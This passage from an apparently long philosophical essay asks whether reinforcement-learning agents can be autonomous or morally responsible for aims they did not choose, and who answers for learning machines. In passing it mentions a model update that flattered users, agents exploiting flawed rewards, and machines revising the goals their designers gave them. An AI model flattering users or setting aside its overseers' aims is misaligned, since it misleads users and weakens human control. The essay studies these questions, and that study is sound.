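In his mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value of each step. The learner never observes θ directly and treats each signal as evidence of it. If the signal is right on average, a standard method with a table of estimates still converges on the correct values. For example, if a food has a basic value of 2 and its signals vary between 0 and 4 with an average of 2, the estimate settles at 2. If the signal instead responds to sugar and averages 7, the estimate settles at 7, unless the learner has other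 evidence that the signal overstates the value of sweet foods.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of somebody who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. This doesn't settle much, because a textbook learner could also want the doughnut less if it predicted worse health and therefore less reward. The button is a better test, because a textbook learner that understood it would have every reason to keep pressing it.

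If de Font-Reaulx is right, an agent can knowingly act against its reward signal, and a bad signal need not produce a bad agent. But he also says that basic value never changes, so Sripada can make the same argument about basic value instead of the reward function. An agent whose basic value favours cruelty could correct misleading signals about what is cruel and would still prefer cruelty.

A stronger objection to the second premise, made by Turner and others, is that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. The person in the earlier example who avoids an addictive drug may know that her brain would find it rewarding. Sripada defines acting knowingly as acting with accurate estimates of future reward, so by his definition she is acting in ignorance or by mistake. Yet she isn't missing any fact about the drug. She is following her learned values rather than her reward function.

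Sripada could reply that enough learning would remove the mismatch. But the agent would have to try the drug for that to happen, and her present values stop her. The reward function then explains how she came to have her values, but it doesn't limit what she can knowingly choose. A critic could still argue, as Strawson does, that she isn't responsible for her values because she didn't choose her history.

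The argument may also not apply to people. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that the brain seems to have several systems for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, a person has no single reward function, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, a person may not have one at all. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values can't be identified only with the rewards of outcomes or the expected value of actions. For example, if an honest person never thinks of lying as an option, her honesty consists partly in which possibilities she considers.

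None of this applies to a machine whose designers gave it a single reward function and trained it until it followed that function closely. For such a machine, the second premise is roughly true, so the question is whether the conclusion follows.

### Can an agent own aims it did not choose?

Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if causes beyond their control made them who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone responsible for their behaviour is, roughly, to attribute certain capacities to them and to see the behaviour as arising in the right way from the use of those capacities. Compatibilists disagree about which capacities matter. Harry Frankfurt thought it was enough to act on a desire that you want to act on. Others require the agent to be able to recognise and respond to reasons. Neither condition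 requires the agent to have chosen its original aims.

Sripada himself defended a theory of this type in 2015, the "deep self" theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, people are responsible for actions that express what they most deeply care about, and it doesn't obviously require them to have chosen what they care about. In the talk, he says that reinforcement learners can't be "(truly)" responsible, which leaves room for a weaker kind of responsibility.

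Compatibilists can also point out that he illustrates his conclusion with a bad reward function. A woman might be so kind that she couldn't knowingly and competently be cruel. Most of us would still praise her for helping a stranger, and many would praise her more because she couldn't choose cruelty. If she can deserve praise without being able to choose otherwise, then responsibility doesn't always require that ability. In 1980 the philosopher Susan Wolf argued that blame requires the ability to do better, but praise doesn't require the ability to do worse.

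On that view, Sripada's conclusion is plausible for an agent whose reward function gives no weight to anyone else's suffering, because moral reasons can't motivate it. The conclusion is much less plausible for the agent that wants to do whatever morality requires. That agent didn't choose its aim, but it responds to moral reasons, revises its principles, and can make mistakes that it would regret.

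Even a selfish agent can respond to blame if blame has consequences. Suppose stealing cheese earns it a reward of 10 and being punished subtracts 15. The total is −5, so it stops stealing, although its reward function hasn't changed. This justifies punishment as a deterrent, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves to be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy, but that whether we should punish them depends on why we think it reasonable to punish people.

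### Does it matter who supplied the reward?

Sripada treats rewards set by designers and by biology alike, so if people are reinforcement learners, they are no more responsible than machines. Anyone who excuses the machine but blames the person has to find a relevant difference between an engineered reward and an evolved one. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in manipulation arguments, which compare ordinary people with people whom someone else has secretly shaped.

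Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as acting on desires he accepts as his own.

- Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
- His community trained him strictly in childhood to reason selfishly.
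- He grew up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Most people think Plum isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no step from one case to the next changes enough to make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the last case either. Compatibilists either argue that one of the steps does make him responsible or accept that he can be responsible even when neuroscientists have programmed him.

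In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that the person who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. If both worlds are deterministic and that person isn't responsible, it is hard to see why someone who grew from an ordinary egg would be.

A robot whose designers gave it its reward function resembles Plum in the second case. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account of autonomy to argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required for moral agency would lack autonomy because of its history as a product of engineering. Unlike Sripada's argument, theirs is meant to excuse robots without excusing everybody.

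Manipulation most clearly undermines autonomy when somebody replaces values an adult already has. If a generous woman wakes up greedy because a surgeon altered her brain overnight, her greed isn't hers in the way her generosity was. But neither a new robot nor a newborn child has earlier values to override. Everyone starts with values they didn't choose, so if that were enough to rule out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

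One could say that the difference is that a designer has intentions and evolution has none. Pereboom responds by asking us to replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has exactly the same effects on Plum. Plum seems no more responsible than before. A manipulator's intentions give us a second person to blame, but they don't seem to change how much control Plum has.

How much the designer fixed may matter more. The goddess arranges one particular act, whereas a designer who writes a reward may have little idea what the system will learn. Randløv and Alstrøm, for example, did not arrange for their bicycle to ride in circles. But Sripada's reply about randomness shows that unpredictability alone doesn't give an agent control. So the agent also needs to be able to respond to reasons its designer never considered.

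Continuing control may matter too. Evolution can't change what a particular adult finds rewarding, but a company can change its model's reward, retrain the model, and replace it if the company doesn't like the result. This makes such a model closer to the first of Pereboom's cases than any ordinary person is. This control is a better reason to doubt the model's autonomy than the fact that somebody designed it.

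### Machines that would set their own aims

Some writers think a machine could become autonomous only by going beyond the aims people gave it. Campolo, in *Free agents* (2023), argues that a system that perfectly follows the rule "Do not harm any human" still acts on its designer's understanding of good and bad and has none of its own. He says the same of any agent that only optimises a number its designer defined.

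He proposes an agent that starts with its designer's evaluation of states of the world and later revises it by reasoning. In an invented example, the designer gives a value of 5 to pleasing the owner and 1 to helping a stranger. The agent learns to reason because reasoning helps it get what it values. It then reasons about the values themselves, decides that the stranger's pain matters as much as the owner's, and raises the value of helping a stranger to 6, so it now helps the stranger first.

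Campolo also suggests a way to try something similar with a language model. A person tells the model what objective it was trained on and asks what objective would produce a more ethical model. The person then trains a new model on that objective, and can repeat the process. Campolo treats the person and the model together as one agent that has revised its own evaluation.

Sripada's objection to learned rewards applies here too. A person chose to ask for a more ethical model, and the first model's idea of "ethical" came from its training. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem, calling the initial evaluation "extremely central". Campolo replied that he expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but doesn't know how much. He says he is aiming for an agent that behaves ethically, not one that is "100% free, whatever that means", and concedes that the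 designer may supply the mechanism that makes the agent act on its new values.

His example of Alfred supports this modest view of freedom. Alfred grows up in a cult that censors outside ideas and teaches him to reason badly, so his thinking isn't fully independent. A person who grows up with access to other ideas and good ways of judging them is freer than Alfred, though she didn't choose her starting point either. If freedom of thought is a matter of degree, a machine could have some of it without having written its first reward.

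Hew, in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), sets a stricter test. It traces a machine's rules to whatever supplied them, then traces that supplier's rules to their own source, and so on. If every chain leads to people outside the system, the machine deserves no praise or blame, and those people are responsible for it. A mousetrap fails this test. In Hew's view, machine learning systems fail too, because their behaviour changes but the program that changes it stays as a programmer wrote it.

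Hew doesn't think a long chain of machines building machines reduces anyone's responsibility. If the last machine builds a mousetrap, the trap is the same as one made by hand. To pass the test, a system would have to rewrite even the parts that do the rewriting, until none of the rules people had supplied were left. Hew claims only that foreseeable technology can't do this, not that it is impossible.

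The test treats people differently from machines without fully explaining why. Hew says that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules, so her chain loops back to herself. But experience changes her behaviour through learning mechanisms she didn't write, much as it changes a robot's. In the table-edge example, the designer supplied the robot's learning method, but the robot learned the connection between a dark reading and a fall from the table. If an adult counts as a supplier of her rules because she learned and reflected on them, a machine that did the same should count too.

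Engineers call a car autonomous if it can drive without human guidance, even though someone else chose its goal. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this full autonomy and argues that a machine could have it, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build such a machine today.

The main argument he opposes is what he calls the finality argument. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paper clips. It expects to make a million if it keeps this goal and a thousand if it adopts another. Since it judges both options by the number of paper clips, it keeps the goal. This argument is similar to Sripada's third premise, but it is about planning rather than learning.

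Totschnig replies that a machine's goal depends on how it understands the world. If a machine built to make paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip paper together, it is unclear whether the bent wires it is making are still paper clips. More precise wording can't settle every such question in advance, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, we would be unsure how to follow an instruction from an earlier century that mentioned the "aether". As the machine learns, it may reinterpret its goal in ways nobody foresaw.

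This is a good point about goals stated in words, but it applies less well to a reward computed by a sensor or a few lines of code. If a detector gives 1 for each object of a certain shape, the reward stays the same even if the machine's concept of a paper clip changes. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, discusses the difference between a fixed, measurable quantity and the more abstract idea of a goal. The machine's learned aims may still change, but reinterpreting a goal is not the same as choosing one.

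Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would give up any goal without that support. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but a machine could understand that people consider its goal worthless and still not care, like Sripada's selfish agent. Campolo is sympathetic to machines that revise their values, but even he finds Totschnig's position hard to defend, because it implies that nobody could build a general intelligence that doesn't revise them. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may be projecting a human self-image onto future AI.

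Totschnig's arguments make it plausible that some machines would revise their goals, but they don't show that every sufficiently intelligent machine would. Whether a particular machine would do so depends on how its learned values, reasoning and reward are connected, and its builders decide much of that.

### Who answers for a learning machine?

Courts, companies and accident investigators have to assign responsibility even while philosophers disagree about autonomy. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Hew divides Matthias's argument into three claims. First, such machines are somewhat unpredictable, but they do jobs that simpler machines can't. Second, as other methods replace hand-written code, more and more layers separate the manufacturer from the machine's behaviour. Third, the machine's rules can change while it is in use. Matthias concludes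 that it would be unjust to blame the people involved, and that blaming the machine doesn't fit our usual practices.

Tigard notes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) that the gap may be widening as people rely more on such systems. The gap matters most in areas such as medicine and war, where many people think an action is permissible only if somebody can be held responsible for it.

Hew accepts that learning machines can be unpredictable, but holds that people who choose to build or use one take on responsibility for it. Matthias suggests that society as a whole chooses to use risky technology. Hew replies that individuals make these choices, and that anyone who forces them to is responsible instead. If a military robot made an unauthorised attack, he would ask whether the machine was faulty or somebody had misused a working one. A fault would point towards the programmer being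 responsible, and misuse towards the commanding officer.

This reply is strongest if it separates being answerable from being to blame. People are answerable for a system if they must explain what it did, compensate those it harmed, and fix or withdraw it. They are to blame if they knew, or should have known, that they were doing something wrong. A company can be answerable for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, just as the owner of a dog with no history of biting may still have to pay for an injury.

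How much blame the designers deserve depends on what they could have found out. A team that released a car trained on the earlier driving reward, under which ten fast steps make up for a collision, would have little excuse, because they could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic. The developers of an agent that runs past a coin in a new level have a better excuse, since their reward was correct. But researchers have now documented such failures, so developers of later systems can be expected to vary the training situations and test for them.

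The people answerable for a system also have to give a real explanation of what it did. Knoks and Slavkovik point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative justification. They argue that the moral status of a learner's behaviour must depend on at least some of the states, the actions, the reward signals, the learning algorithm and the policy. People choose or approve most of these and can say why. When OpenAI's update began flattering users, for example, the company could explain which reward signal it had added and why it thought the change had gone wrong.

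Several organisations often share responsibility for a widely used system. One may write the reward, another may train the system further, and a third may use it in a way that neither of the others tested. Each can blame the others, which can leave a gap in responsibility even when everyone agrees that the machine isn't to blame. Contracts and laws can close much of this gap by specifying in advance who must test the system, who must monitor it and who can switch it off. This doesn't require settling whether the machine is autonomous, because even if it were, the people who chose its reward and released it would still have to answer for those decisions.
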